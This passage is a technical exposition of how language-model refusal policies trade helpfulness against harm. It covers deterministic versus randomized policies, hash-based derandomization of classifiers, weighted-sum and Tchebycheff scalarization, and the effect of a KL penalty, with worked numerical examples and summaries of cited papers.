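The theorem does not guarantee that a best policy exists. Feinberg and Piunovskiy give an example in which an agent picks a number strictly between 0 and 1 and receives it as a reward, so a larger reward is always available. This can't happen when each state has finitely many actions, as is the case for a language model whose responses have limited length.

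For decisions with a single step, the theorem is closely related to Lyapunov's convexity theorem. Suppose a policy can only answer or refuse, and refusing scores zero on both helpfulness and harm. A deterministic policy is then a set of prompts to answer, and each set has a total helpfulness and a total harm. Lyapunov's theorem implies that if no single prompt has any weight, the pairs of totals for all sets of prompts form a convex set. So for any two sets of prompts, a third has totals exactly halfway between theirs.

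When one policy answers every prompt and the other refuses every prompt, a deterministic policy can match a fair coin toss between them on both objectives. The prompts can be arranged along a line from 0 to 1 so that each stretch contains a share of the total helpfulness equal to its length. A window of length one half then contains half the helpfulness wherever it is placed. The window's leftmost and rightmost positions together cover the whole line, so if it contains less than half of the total harm at one end, it contains more than half at the other. Because no single prompt has positive weight, the harm in the window changes continuously as the window slides, and at some position it is exactly half. A policy that answers only the prompts in the window at that position has the same helpfulness and harm as the coin toss.

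In the continuous version of the example, this window runs from 0.25 to 0.75. A policy that answers the prompts inside it has helpfulness 0.5 and harm 0.25, the same as tossing a fair coin on every prompt. (It would be better to answer all the prompts below 0.707, which does the same harm, but the theorem guarantees only a match.)

Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz used Lyapunov's theorem around 1950 to prove the first results of this kind, for problems with one step and finitely many actions. Feinberg and Piunovskiy give a geometric proof and show that Lyapunov's theorem follows from their result for the spaces that normally arise in practice.

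The result also helps with training. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) uses the atomless condition to prove that, for deterministic policies, adding the constraint to the objective with the right multiplier gives the same best value as imposing the constraint directly. The two values differ in the ten-prompt example, where the multiplier of $10/7$ gives an upper limit of 0.657 on helpfulness but the best deterministic policy scores 0.6. This difference is the duality gap, and it disappears in the atomless case.

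### How far real traffic fits

Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to a language model that accepts prompts of limited length, because there are only finitely many such prompts and so at least one has positive probability. In practice, the frequency of individual prompts is what matters.

The distribution of long conversations is close to atomless, because a request that includes someone's own code or several paragraphs of their draft is almost always unique. A later message such as "yes, go on" may be very common, but the policy responds to the whole conversation, which is still rare.

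Many people, however, send the same short opening prompt, such as a greeting, a homework question, or a jailbreak (a text meant to get around a model's safeguards) copied from a website. Deterministic policies can lose a lot only when a common prompt is also a borderline case. A greeting might make up a noticeable share of traffic, but there is no reason to randomize on it, because a full answer does no harm.

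The relevant share depends on which prompts enter the average. Suppose one request in a thousand is about drug doses, and a fifth of those use the same wording. That wording makes up 0.02% of all traffic, but if the developer sets a separate harm limit for questions about drug doses, the wording makes up 20% of the traffic under that limit. People who send the same words for different purposes count as sending one prompt, unless the policy has other information that tells them apart.

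In a test set of 250 distinct prompts, each prompt makes up 0.4% of the set. If helpfulness and harmlessness are both scored from 0 to 1 and averaged over the whole set, a deterministic policy can match any point on the Pareto front to within 0.004 on each objective. The two measured averages are therefore weak evidence of whether a model is choosing between policies at random or using one policy on some prompts and another on the rest.

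### Making a stochastic rule deterministic

A developer may have trained a stochastic rule and want a deterministic rule with about the same averages. *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, 2019) studies this problem for classifiers that choose between two labels, such as "spam" and "not spam". Constrained training often produces stochastic classifiers. Answering or refusing a prompt is also a choice between two options. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that a policy answers prompt $x$.

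The usual method is thresholding, which answers whenever $f(x)$ is above one half. It works well if $f(x)$ is usually near 0 or 1. But if $f(x)$ is 0.51 for every prompt, the stochastic rule refuses 49% of the time and the thresholded rule never refuses, however many prompts there are. Greedy decoding can have a similar effect on a model's refusals.

Cotter and colleagues analyse an alternative that uses a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. It works as follows:

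1. The developer picks a hash function $h$ at random, once, from a suitable family. It assigns each prompt to one of $k$ buckets.
2. Each bucket has its own threshold, $(2h(x)-1)/(2k)$. With ten buckets, the thresholds are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95.
3. The rule answers if $f(x)$ is at least the threshold for the prompt's bucket.

A prompt with $f(x) = 0.3$ gets an answer in three of the ten buckets. Over many such prompts, the rule answers about 30%, as the stochastic rule would. Each prompt keeps its bucket, so it gets the same treatment every time someone sends it, whereas ordinary sampling makes a fresh draw at every request.

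Hashing comes with a guarantee if any two different prompts get independent buckets. Suppose that the developer cares about $m$ averages, such as the over-refusal rate and the harmful-compliance rate, and treats every prompt separately. When $k$ is large, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of hash function, the error in every one of these averages is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{\delta} \sum_x D(x)^2 f(x)\,(1-f(x))},$$

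where $D(x)$ is the prompt's share of the traffic that enters the average in question. With a million equally frequent prompts, two averages, $\delta = 0.05$ and $f(x) = 0.5$ throughout, this comes to about 0.003.

With a thousand prompts, the hash function's error comes to 0.1, a hundred times the one-prompt bound. That bound applies when the developer knows all the scores and chooses the best response to each prompt. A hash function doesn't require knowing how helpful or harmful each response is, but because it assigns prompts without regard to the scores, its error shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of prompts.

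No method can get around repeated prompts completely. Cotter and colleagues prove that for any stochastic rule $f$, there is some average on which every deterministic rule differs from it by at least

$$\max_x \; D(x)\,\min\{f(x),\, 1-f(x)\}.$$

A deterministic rule either always or never answers a given prompt, so its answer rate on that prompt differs from the stochastic rule's rate, $f(x)$, by at least the smaller of $f(x)$ and $1-f(x)$. If a prompt makes up 5% of traffic and the stochastic rule answers it 40% of the time, the difference weighted by traffic is at least $0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.02$. This lower bound is small if the stochastic rule almost always or almost never answers the most common prompts, even if it is highly random on rare ones.

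Cotter and colleagues also show how to make a classifier deterministic when it picks one of several deterministic classifiers at random. Such a classifier corresponds to a random mixture of policies. They sort the inputs by a score, divide them into bins whose sizes match the mixing probabilities, and assign one classifier to each bin. An assistant could similarly send 70% of prompts to a bolder policy and 30% to a more cautious one, with the same prompt always going to the same policy.

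One set of experiments compared the methods on six datasets, using mixtures of three to five linear classifiers. The goal was a high rate of correct positive predictions that was similar for a protected group and the whole population. On test data about which law students would pass the bar exam, thresholding changed the main score by 0.099, while hashing changed it by 0.001. On Wikipedia comments, where the task was to identify acceptable ones, thresholding changed the score by 0.024 and hashing by 0.004. Thresholding did slightly better than hashing on data about repeat offending, but did poorly on three of the six datasets.

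### Similar prompts and different treatment

Hashing removes randomness only when an input is repeated exactly. Cotter and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that catches 99% of spam. If the filter makes a fresh draw for each email, a spammer can send hundreds of copies and expect some to get through. With a hashed filter, identical copies all get the same result, but the spammer can change the spacing and try again. A language model user can likewise try again by adding a comma to the prompt. Two people who ask nearly the same question may also be treated differently, which raises questions of fairness as well as security.

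One remedy is to cluster similar prompts and hash the cluster instead of the prompt, so that similar prompts share a threshold. But someone has to decide what counts as similar, and the averages become less accurate because there are fewer clusters than prompts.

A deterministic policy may not have to treat similar prompts differently to achieve good averages. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (2019), a referee saw no reason why a classifier that treats similar inputs alike should do worse on averages over groups. The ten-prompt example supports this view. The best deterministic policy answers every prompt up to a certain level of harm and refuses the rest, so if similarly worded prompts have similar harm, it treats nearly all of them alike. Inconsistent treatment arises when the developer doesn't know the scores well enough to find a better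 deterministic rule directly and instead copies a stochastic rule whose probabilities are far from 0 and 1.

For developers who do want to copy a stochastic rule, Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, work out how much similar treatment is possible. They need a distance $d(x,x')$ between 0 and 1 for every pair of inputs. A stochastic rule is metric-fair if

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \alpha\, d(x,x') + \beta$$

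for every pair. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, for example, two prompts at distance 0.05 have answer probabilities that differ by at most 0.05. For a randomly chosen deterministic rule, the left side becomes the probability that the two prompts get different treatment.

Ordinary hashing is almost as bad as possible by this standard. If the stochastic rule answers each of two nearly identical prompts about half the time, hashing answers only one of them with probability close to one half, as if a separate coin were tossed for each prompt.

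At the other extreme, the developer can draw a single threshold and use it for every prompt. This preserves metric fairness exactly, since two prompts get different treatment only if the threshold falls between their answer probabilities. The averages are also correct in expectation over the thresholds the developer might have drawn. But the developer draws only one, so if $f(x)$ is 0.5 for every borderline prompt, the rule will answer all of them or none.

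Wu and colleagues compromise by using locality-sensitive hashing. They first apply a hash function that puts two inputs in different buckets with probability equal to the distance between them, and then apply an ordinary hash to the buckets. Nearby prompts usually share a bucket and therefore a threshold, while distant prompts usually don't. Compared with the original rule, $\alpha$ rises by at most one half and $\beta$ by a small amount that shrinks as the number of possible thresholds grows.

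In the paper's example, the original rule has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, and there are 500 possible thresholds. The probability that two prompts at distance 0.05 get different treatment is then at most about 8%. With probability at least three quarters over the choice of hash functions, at least 76% of pairs within this distance get the same treatment.

This improvement may make the averages less accurate. If a thousand rewordings of one request fall in the same bucket and have the same answer probability, they all get the same treatment, so the error can be almost as large as if people had sent the same wording every time. The method also needs a suitable distance. Locality-sensitive hash functions exist for several standard distances, including cosine distance between vectors, so a developer could use vectors that represent the meaning of prompts. But prompts that are close by this measure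 may still differ greatly in how harmful an answer would be. Wu and colleagues allow the features that measure similarity to differ from those that determine the decision, and let the developer choose both.

### What the one-prompt bound assumes

The one-prompt bound assumes the helpfulness and harm scores are known. Randomness may help more if the scores come from unreliable data. Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, consider a learner whose training examples include a fraction $\eta$ that an adversary has replaced. A randomized classifier can achieve an error rate just above $\eta$, but in some simple cases no deterministic classifier can get below $2\eta$. If 5% of the data is replaced, the error rates are just above 5% for the randomized classifier and at least 10% for any deterministic one. This problem is harder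 than meeting a single harm limit with known scores, because the learner can't tell which of several possible rules is correct and has to do reasonably well under each.

The bound also assumes that the developer can choose the response to each prompt separately. A trained network computes all its response probabilities from the same parameters, and training it to refuse one prompt may also make it refuse similar ones. If a network can't be trained to answer the sixth prompt and refuse the seventh, it may not be able to implement the best deterministic policy in the ten-prompt example. A random mixture of two trained networks could then achieve a value pair that no single network of the same kind can, even with very many prompts.

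## Whether weighted-sum training can find every trade-off

A developer who wants to mix two networks has to train them first, and reinforcement learning needs a single number to maximize. In weighted-sum training, or linear scalarization, that number is a fixed combination of the scores. With weight $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on harmlessness, a response earns

$$r_w(x,y) = w\,r_1(x,y) + (1-w)\,r_2(x,y), \qquad 0 \le w \le 1.$$

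A policy's average reward is then $wV_1(\pi) + (1-w)V_2(\pi)$. Varying $w$ should produce different trade-offs, but researchers disagree about whether it can produce all of them.

### How a weight picks a point

All value pairs with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Raising the sum moves the line outwards without changing its slope, and the best policy for $w$ lies where the line last touches the achievable set. Changing $w$ tilts the line. At $w = 0.5$ it slopes down at 45 degrees, and as $w$ approaches 1 it becomes nearly vertical and touches the set at its most helpful point.

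If both weights are positive, the policy that maximizes the weighted sum is on the Pareto front, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher weighted sum. It is harder to determine whether every point on the front maximizes the weighted sum for some choice of weights.

In the earlier example with three responses, refusing scores (0, 1), complying scores (1, 0) and the partial answer scores (0.4, 0.4). Their weighted sums are $1-w$, $w$ and 0.4. One of the first two sums is always at least 0.5, so the partial answer never has the highest weighted sum, although neither of the other responses dominates it. On a plot of the scores, it lies below the straight line between the other two. A better partial answer, at (0.7, 0.7), would have the highest weighted sum for every $w$ between 0.3 and 0.7.

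If the developer allows only deterministic policies, weighted-sum training therefore misses a point on the Pareto front, the partial answer. If policies may randomize, it misses no point on the front in this example, because an even mixture of refusing and complying dominates the partial answer, which is then no longer on the front.

### The dispute about dents

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that fixed weights "provably" fail to capture the non-convex parts of a Pareto front. They rely on the geometric argument above and cite the survey by Roijers and colleagues, among others. They consider the problem especially serious for language models because a model's scores depend on its parameters in a highly nonlinear way. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda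 and colleagues (2026), who work on simulated control tasks, also describe weighted sums as limited to the convex regions of the front.

But Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved that for a large class of problems the front has no non-convex regions. Their proof covers Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. Policies may randomize but must be stationary, so the action probabilities depend only on the current state. Lu, Herman and Yu prove that the achievable set of such policies is convex, although researchers had believed for more than a decade that it was irregularly shaped.

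One of their proofs uses occupancy measures. The other considers a policy that is not optimal for any weights, positive or negative, and shows that small changes to its action probabilities can move its value pair in any direction. A policy at the bottom of a dent would be a counterexample, since it could not move outwards. (The changes may have to involve several states at once, because changing one state's probabilities may only trade one objective against the other.)

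As with the polygons earlier, we can draw a straight line through any point on the front so that the whole convex set lies on one side. The line's slope corresponds to nonnegative weights, so every Pareto-optimal value pair is optimal for some weights, though one of the weights may be zero.

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, reach the same conclusion for language models. Panacea is a method for training one model that adapts to whatever weights a user enters. Their theorem makes two assumptions:

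- For every choice of weights, the model can reach the maximum of the combined objective.
- The model can represent every probability distribution over responses.

Under the second assumption, the model can represent any random mixture of two policies. The achievable set is then convex, and the argument about straight lines applies again.

This proof scores the two branches of the random choice separately and averages the results. That is exact for average rewards, but Panacea's training objectives also contain logarithms of the model's own response probabilities. With supervised training, or with rewards and a KL penalty (which lowers the score as the model moves away from a reference model), the merged policy scores at least as high as the average of the two branches, so the trade-off curve cannot have a dent. With direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the ratio between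 the probabilities of a preferred and a rejected response, the merged policy can score lower than the average, so the proof does not hold as written.

The two sides' claims are compatible. A weighted sum can't select a trade-off that lies in a dent in the frontier, and the full set of trade-offs that stochastic policies can achieve has no dents. The two sides disagree about whether a trained network can reach every trade-off that stochastic policies can.

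### Policies and network parameters

A dent can appear when the network cannot represent some of the policies between two that it can represent. Nonlinear dependence on the parameters does not create a dent by itself. Suppose a network has one parameter $\theta$, complies with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and otherwise refuses. Although $p$ is nonlinear in $\theta$, the value pair $(p, 1-p)$ still covers the whole chord except its end points as $\theta$ varies.

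For example, suppose that a full answer has two parts and the network includes each part independently with the same probability $p$. It complies with probability $p^2$, refuses with probability $(1-p)^2$, and otherwise gives a partial answer worth (0.4, 0.4). Its value pair is

$$\big(0.8p + 0.2p^2,\;\; 1 - 1.2p + 0.2p^2\big).$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is (0.45, 0.45), which is below the line between refusing and complying. For every $w$, the weighted sum is a convex function of $p$, so it is highest at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$, and no value in between does better under weighted-sum training. If the network could check whether it had included the first part, it could reproduce a coin toss between refusing and complying and score (0.5, 0.5).

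*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) proves that some real, though very small, networks have this problem. These networks predict several quantities from the same input. They pass the input through a shared layer, then apply a separate set of weights for each task to that layer's output, with no nonlinear steps. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its lowest possible error at the same time. If it has fewer, reducing one task's error can increase another's.

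Hu and colleagues analyse the cases where the shared layer has one unit or $k-1$ units, where $k$ is the number of tasks. The achievable set then consists of $2^{k-1}$ curved surfaces, and a balanced solution may lie in a valley where these surfaces meet, which no choice of weights can select. With a single unit, weighted sums can find the whole front if one can flip the signs of some tasks' best predictions so that no two tasks' predictions are negatively correlated. Under mild technical assumptions, this condition is also necessary. When the best predictions point in random directions, the probability that the condition holds falls very quickly as the number of tasks grows.

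They tested this on robot-arm data, using a network with one shared unit to predict three torques. For each of 100,000 randomly drawn weight vectors, they calculated the best network exactly, so poor training can't explain the result. The solutions clustered near the corners of the front and along parts of its edges, leaving much of the middle empty. Two algorithms designed to improve all the tasks at once found balanced solutions there.

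Hu and colleagues fill the gap by choosing between networks at random. They drew 100,000 pairs of weight vectors, found the best network for each vector, and mixed the two networks in each pair in a random proportion. The mixtures covered the middle range of trade-offs. They also dominated the balanced solutions from the two other algorithms, so a random choice between networks that weighted sums had found was better, on average, than the solutions that weighted sums had missed.

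Weighted sums can also miss trade-offs when policies must be deterministic, just as they can when the network is small. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which they miss a Pareto-optimal deterministic policy, and notes that the theorem of Lu, Herman and Yu holds only for stochastic policies. Greedy decoding makes a language model deterministic, so it can create dents in the frontier, but these are small when no single prompt has much weight. The theorem can also fail for scores that are not plain averages, such as helpfulness averaged over safe responses only.

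It is less clear how far large language models escape the problem. Zhong and colleagues say their two assumptions are easy to satisfy, and a language model can at least read what it has written so far, unlike the network with the two-part answer. But Panacea trains only a small set of additional parameters, and the same parameters must produce the right probabilities on every prompt, which is a much stronger requirement than being able to produce any distribution on one prompt.

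Even with a convex set, a single weight vector can't reach some policies that are Pareto optimal prompt by prompt. In the earlier ten-prompt example, a policy might refuse the least harmful request and answer the most harmful one. No other policy is at least as good on both objectives for every prompt and better on either objective for some prompt, because changing either response trades help against harm. But refusing the most harmful request and answering the least harmful one would give the same average helpfulness with less average harm, so no positive weights select the original policy. Lu, Herman and Yu distinguish this prompt-by-prompt optimality from optimality for a given starting state, or for an average over starting states, and show that only the latter guarantees that suitable weights exist.

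### Why most weights lead to a corner

Weighted-sum training can find every point on the front in principle, but it doesn't give a developer much control. Lu, Herman and Yu show that almost every choice of weights lands on a corner of the front. In their main example, an agent has two states and two actions. After each action it is equally likely to stay or move to the other state, and the discount factor is 0.5. The two actions earn rewards of (1, 5) and (5, 1) in the first state, and (10, 1) and (5, 2) in the second. The table gives the total discounted rewards of the four deterministic policies, starting from the first state, and the weights on the first objective that select each policy.

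| Reward in first state | Reward in second state | Value pair | Weights that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | (5, 2) | (4, 8.5) | below 1/6 |
| (1, 5) | (10, 1) | (6.5, 8) | between 1/6 and 1/2 |
| (5, 1) | (10, 1) | (12.5, 2) | above 1/2 |
| (5, 1) | (5, 2) | (10, 2.5) | none |

None of the four policies dominates another, but the last one lies below the front for stochastic policies, whose corners are the other three. Weighted-sum training can end between these corners only at the weights 1/6 and 1/2. At 1/2, every point on the chord from (6.5, 8) to (12.5, 2) has the same weighted sum, 7.25, so training could end at any of them. At 0.49 it should end at one end of the chord, and at 0.51 at the other. Adjusting the weight therefore can't reliably produce a chosen point between them, such as (10, 4.5).

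With many prompts, the jumps may be small. In the ten-prompt example, each request has a different ratio of harm to helpfulness, so the model starts refusing them one at a time as the weight on harm rises. But if the possible responses to every borderline prompt score (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.4), a tiny change in the weight across $w = 0.5$ takes the model from complying with all of them to refusing all of them. Coarse scores, such as a verdict of safe or unsafe, make it more likely that the model will switch on many prompts at the same weight.

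Lu, Herman and Yu address this by adding to every objective a bonus that depends on the policy's action probabilities. The bonus must be strongly concave, which means that the average of two different sets of probabilities always earns a larger bonus than the two sets earn on average, by a margin that grows with the distance between them. One such bonus is entropy, a measure of randomness that is zero when one choice is certain and highest when all choices are equally likely. The bonus makes the front strictly curved, so each pair of positive weights selects exactly one point, and that point moves continuously as the weights change.

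In the three-response example with an entropy bonus of strength 0.1, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{s/0.1}$, where $s$ is the response's weighted score. At $w = 0.5$, it complies or refuses with probability 0.42 each and gives the partial answer with probability 0.16. At $w = 0.55$, it complies with probability 0.63, whereas without the bonus it would always comply.

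With this control, the plain averages at $w = 0.5$ are about (0.484, 0.484) instead of (0.5, 0.5), because the policy sometimes gives the dominated partial answer. A bonus of strength 0.01 almost removes this loss, but the policy then complies more than 99.99% of the time at $w = 0.55$, so its behavior changes almost as abruptly as it does without the bonus.

Lu, Herman and Yu tested their method on four simulated robots, with five training runs for each robot and ten randomly drawn weight vectors at every evaluation. The method scored higher than earlier weighted-sum methods on all four. On a hopping robot, a stronger entropy bonus made learning faster and steadier, but the strongest one they tried lowered the final score. Entropy also encourages a learner to explore, so the smoother front may explain only part of the gain.

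Qiu and colleagues also find weighted sums hard to control and prefer Tchebycheff scalarization. The developer sets an ideal score $z_i$ for each objective, and training minimizes the largest weighted shortfall,

$$\max_i \; \lambda_i\,\big(z_i - V_i(\pi)\big).$$

With an ideal of (1, 1) and equal weights of 0.5, refusing and complying each have a largest weighted shortfall of 0.5, and the partial answer has 0.3. Among deterministic policies, this rule therefore picks the partial answer, which lies in the dent. An even mixture of refusing and complying does better, at 0.25. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the best policy is the mixture worth (0.3, 0.7), so the weights also determine the point on the chord. The drawback is that the shortfalls depend on averages, so they can't be reduced to a fixed reward for each response. Qiu and colleagues' algorithm alternates between updating the policy and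 updating a set of intermediate weights.

### What experiments show about convexity

Zhong and colleagues trained Panacea for helpfulness and harmlessness on two 7-billion-parameter models, based on Llama 1 and Llama 2. They evaluated each at 11 evenly spaced weights. Their main measure was hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area between the resulting points and a fixed reference point, so higher is better. They compared Panacea with a method that trains one model per objective and averages the models' parameters.

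| Model and training | Parameter averaging | Panacea, weighted sum | Panacea, Tchebycheff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, reinforcement learning | 517.28 | 915.04 | not reported |
| Llama 2, reinforcement learning | 519.38 | 840.45 | not reported |
| Llama 1, DPO | 0.319 | 0.322 | 0.317 |
| Llama 2, DPO | 0.318 | 0.337 | 0.334 |

(The DPO figures are much smaller because they use the share of labelled pairs that the model ranks correctly, instead of reward scores.)

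Zhong and colleagues describe Panacea's fronts after reinforcement learning as smooth and convex, which fits their theory but is little evidence about the shape of the achievable set. When weighted-sum training works perfectly, it finds only points on the set's outer boundary, and these look convex even if there are dents between them. The Tchebycheff results are a better test because that rule can find points inside a dent. It did not improve hypervolume, which is weak evidence against a large dent in these two cases.

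For Llama 1 with reinforcement learning, Panacea also did better than 11 separate models, each trained for one of the weights. Zhong and colleagues note that researchers usually regard such models as an upper limit, and suggest that learning about one objective helped with the other. At least some of the 11 models had probably not reached the highest possible weighted sum for their weights, because no model of the same kind could have beaten them on that sum if they had.

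A similar explanation fits the results of Lu, Wang and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on the mathematics problems in Math500. The objectives were accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Three runs used fixed weights, one favouring accuracy, one balanced, and one favouring conciseness and clarity. A fourth run changed the weights during training, raising an objective's weight when its gradient was large and pointed in a similar direction to the others', a sign that the model still had much to learn from it. The table gives the results with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. Each figure is an average over a run's undominated checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training.

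| Weights | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, favouring accuracy | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, balanced | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, favouring conciseness and clarity | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Changing during training | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |

The changing weights matched or beat every fixed setting on all three measures. This isn't evidence of a dent in the achievable set, because no policy can dominate the best policy for a fixed set of positive weights, whatever the set's shape. If the averages reflect individual checkpoints, the fixed-weight runs didn't reach the best policies for their own weights. Results were more mixed with another algorithm, RLOO. Changing weights produced shorter and clearer answers, but accuracy was 0.820, compared with 0.830 for the best fixed setting.

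Their other method keeps the developer's weights fixed and multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest checkpoint extends the front. With GRPO and weights favouring accuracy, this raised accuracy from 0.832 to 0.850 and cut the average length from 701 to 619 tokens. With balanced weights, accuracy fell slightly, from 0.832 to 0.825. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, so any gain must come from how training proceeds.

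Lu, Wang and colleagues report that their methods gained little on two other models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where shorter answers consistently meant lower accuracy. They suspect that these models had too little capacity or had already learned what they could. Because brevity and accuracy conflict in these models, a non-convex region of the Pareto front would matter most there.

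Ambadkar and colleagues provide further evidence that the training process often limits which trade-offs a weighted sum finds. In their control tasks, the gradients for different objectives pointed in opposing directions in 36% to 53% of training steps, and combining the objectives early in each update cancelled 60% to 65% of the learning signal. Their method still uses a weighted sum, but applies the weights after limiting how far each objective can move the policy. It produced broader and better fronts than earlier methods, without a rule that can reach dents in the front.

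### The chord test

A developer can check a trained model for dents without knowing the shape of the whole set. Suppose that model A is the more helpful of two models, with value pair $(a_1, a_2)$, and model B is the more harmless, with $(b_1, b_2)$. Model C has a helpfulness $c_1$ between theirs. Choosing A with probability

$$\alpha = \frac{c_1 - b_1}{a_1 - b_1}$$

and B otherwise gives the same average helpfulness as C. The mixture's harmlessness is $\alpha a_2 + (1-\alpha) b_2$. If C's harmlessness $c_2$ is lower than this, C lies below the chord, and a random choice between A and B beats it.

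In the example with two states, the policy worth (10, 2.5) fails the test because choosing the policy worth (12.5, 2) with probability 7/12 and the one worth (6.5, 8) otherwise gives (10, 4.5). The balanced version of Mistral-7B that Li and colleagues trained passes easily. It scored 7.48 on helpfulness and 7.92 on safety, while a random mix of their helpfulness-only and safety-only models with the same average helpfulness would average about −8.7 on safety.

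With two objectives, if exact weighted-sum training misses a point because of a dent, a random mix of two points that it can find does at least as well on average on both objectives. The developer therefore loses nothing by missing that point if only the averages matter and they are willing to randomize, but does lose something if they need one deterministic model or want every user to get a middling response.

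A model may fall below the chord because the network cannot represent anything better or because training stopped too early, and the test cannot distinguish between these causes. If training stopped too early, more of it could also produce a model that beats the mixture. With three objectives, the developer compares C with random choices among up to three models and has to search for mixing probabilities that match or beat C on every score.

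The test requires the same prompts and judge for every model. Adding a constant to one objective's scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't affect the result, but taking square roots can reverse it. If a model is harmless on about 90% of 1,000 prompts, the sampling error in that figure alone is about one percentage point, so a model that appears one point below the chord may be on or above it. Passing the test is provisional, because the model may still lie below a chord between two models that nobody has trained yet.

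## How a KL penalty or a safety constraint changes the best policy

Developers who train a language model with reinforcement learning usually maximize a weighted sum of scores minus a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it was before this stage of training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) explains that the penalty preserves language quality and keeps training from over-optimizing an imperfect reward score. The penalty also makes the best policy stochastic, and a random choice between two tuned models then usually does worse than one policy trained for the trade-off.

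### The best policy under a KL penalty

The charge is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Averaged over prompts, the divergence of a policy $\pi$ from the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi) = \sum_x D(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence of the new policy from the reference is zero if the two policies give the same probabilities to responses on every prompt, and positive otherwise. If the reference refuses half the time and the new policy always refuses, it is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the new policy uses a response that the reference never gives, it is infinite.

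With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and a penalty of strength $\beta > 0$, training maximizes

$$w_1 V_1(\pi) + w_2 V_2(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi).$$

*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) states the problem in the same form but allows any measure of deviation from the reference. With KL, the best policy has a simple formula:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

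where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the weighted reward, which equals $\beta \log(\pi_w/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Substituting this into the objective for one prompt gives, for any policy $\pi$,

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_w(y \mid x)}.$$

The sum is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_w$. It can't be negative, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi_w$, so $\pi_w$ is the only best policy.

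Every response that the reference might give keeps some probability under $\pi_w$. The policy is therefore stochastic whenever the reference is, even if one response scores higher than all the others. It also changes smoothly with the weights. Suppose that the three possible responses are refusing, worth (0, 1), complying, worth (1, 0), and a partial answer worth (0.7, 0.7). Without a penalty, the best policy switches from the partial answer to complying when the weight on helpfulness passes 0.7. With $\beta = 0.2$ and a reference that gives each response equally often, raising the weight from 0.69 to 0.71 only raises the probability of complying from 45% to 48%. (For a uniform reference, KL is a constant minus the entropy, so the penalty acts exactly like the entropy bonus described earlier.)

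### What a mixture of two tuned models gives up

The table gives the results for the same three responses, reference and $\beta$. The last column is the penalized score at equal weights.

| Policy | Refuse | Comply | Partial | Value pair | KL | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | (0.567, 0.567) | 0 | 0.567 |
| Best for helpfulness alone | 0.005 | 0.813 | 0.181 | (0.940, 0.132) | 0.592 | 0.418 |
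| Best for harmlessness alone | 0.813 | 0.005 | 0.181 | (0.132, 0.940) | 0.592 | 0.418 |
| Even mixture of those two | 0.409 | 0.409 | 0.181 | (0.536, 0.536) | 0.058 | 0.525 |
| Best for equal weights | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.576 | (0.615, 0.615) | 0.123 | 0.591 |

The mixture does worse than the equal-weight policy on both objectives and on the penalized score. It also does worse than the reference policy, because tuning for either objective alone makes the partial answer rarer. The Mistral-7B models described earlier ranked in the same order.

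The equal-weight policy has about twice the KL of the mixture, but this explains only part of its advantage. A policy with the same KL as the mixture, 0.058, can score (0.600, 0.600) by giving the partial answer about half the time.

In general, the KL of a mixture is lower than the average KL of the policies in it. This is because $t \log t$ is a strictly convex function of $t$, which makes KL strictly convex in the response probabilities. For two policies A and B that differ on some prompt,

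$$\mathrm{KL}(\alpha \pi_A + (1-\alpha)\pi_B) < \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_A) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_B), \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

The difference between the two sides is the average information one response gives about which policy produced it. In the example, this is 0.592 − 0.058 = 0.534, where the maximum for a fair coin toss is 0.693.

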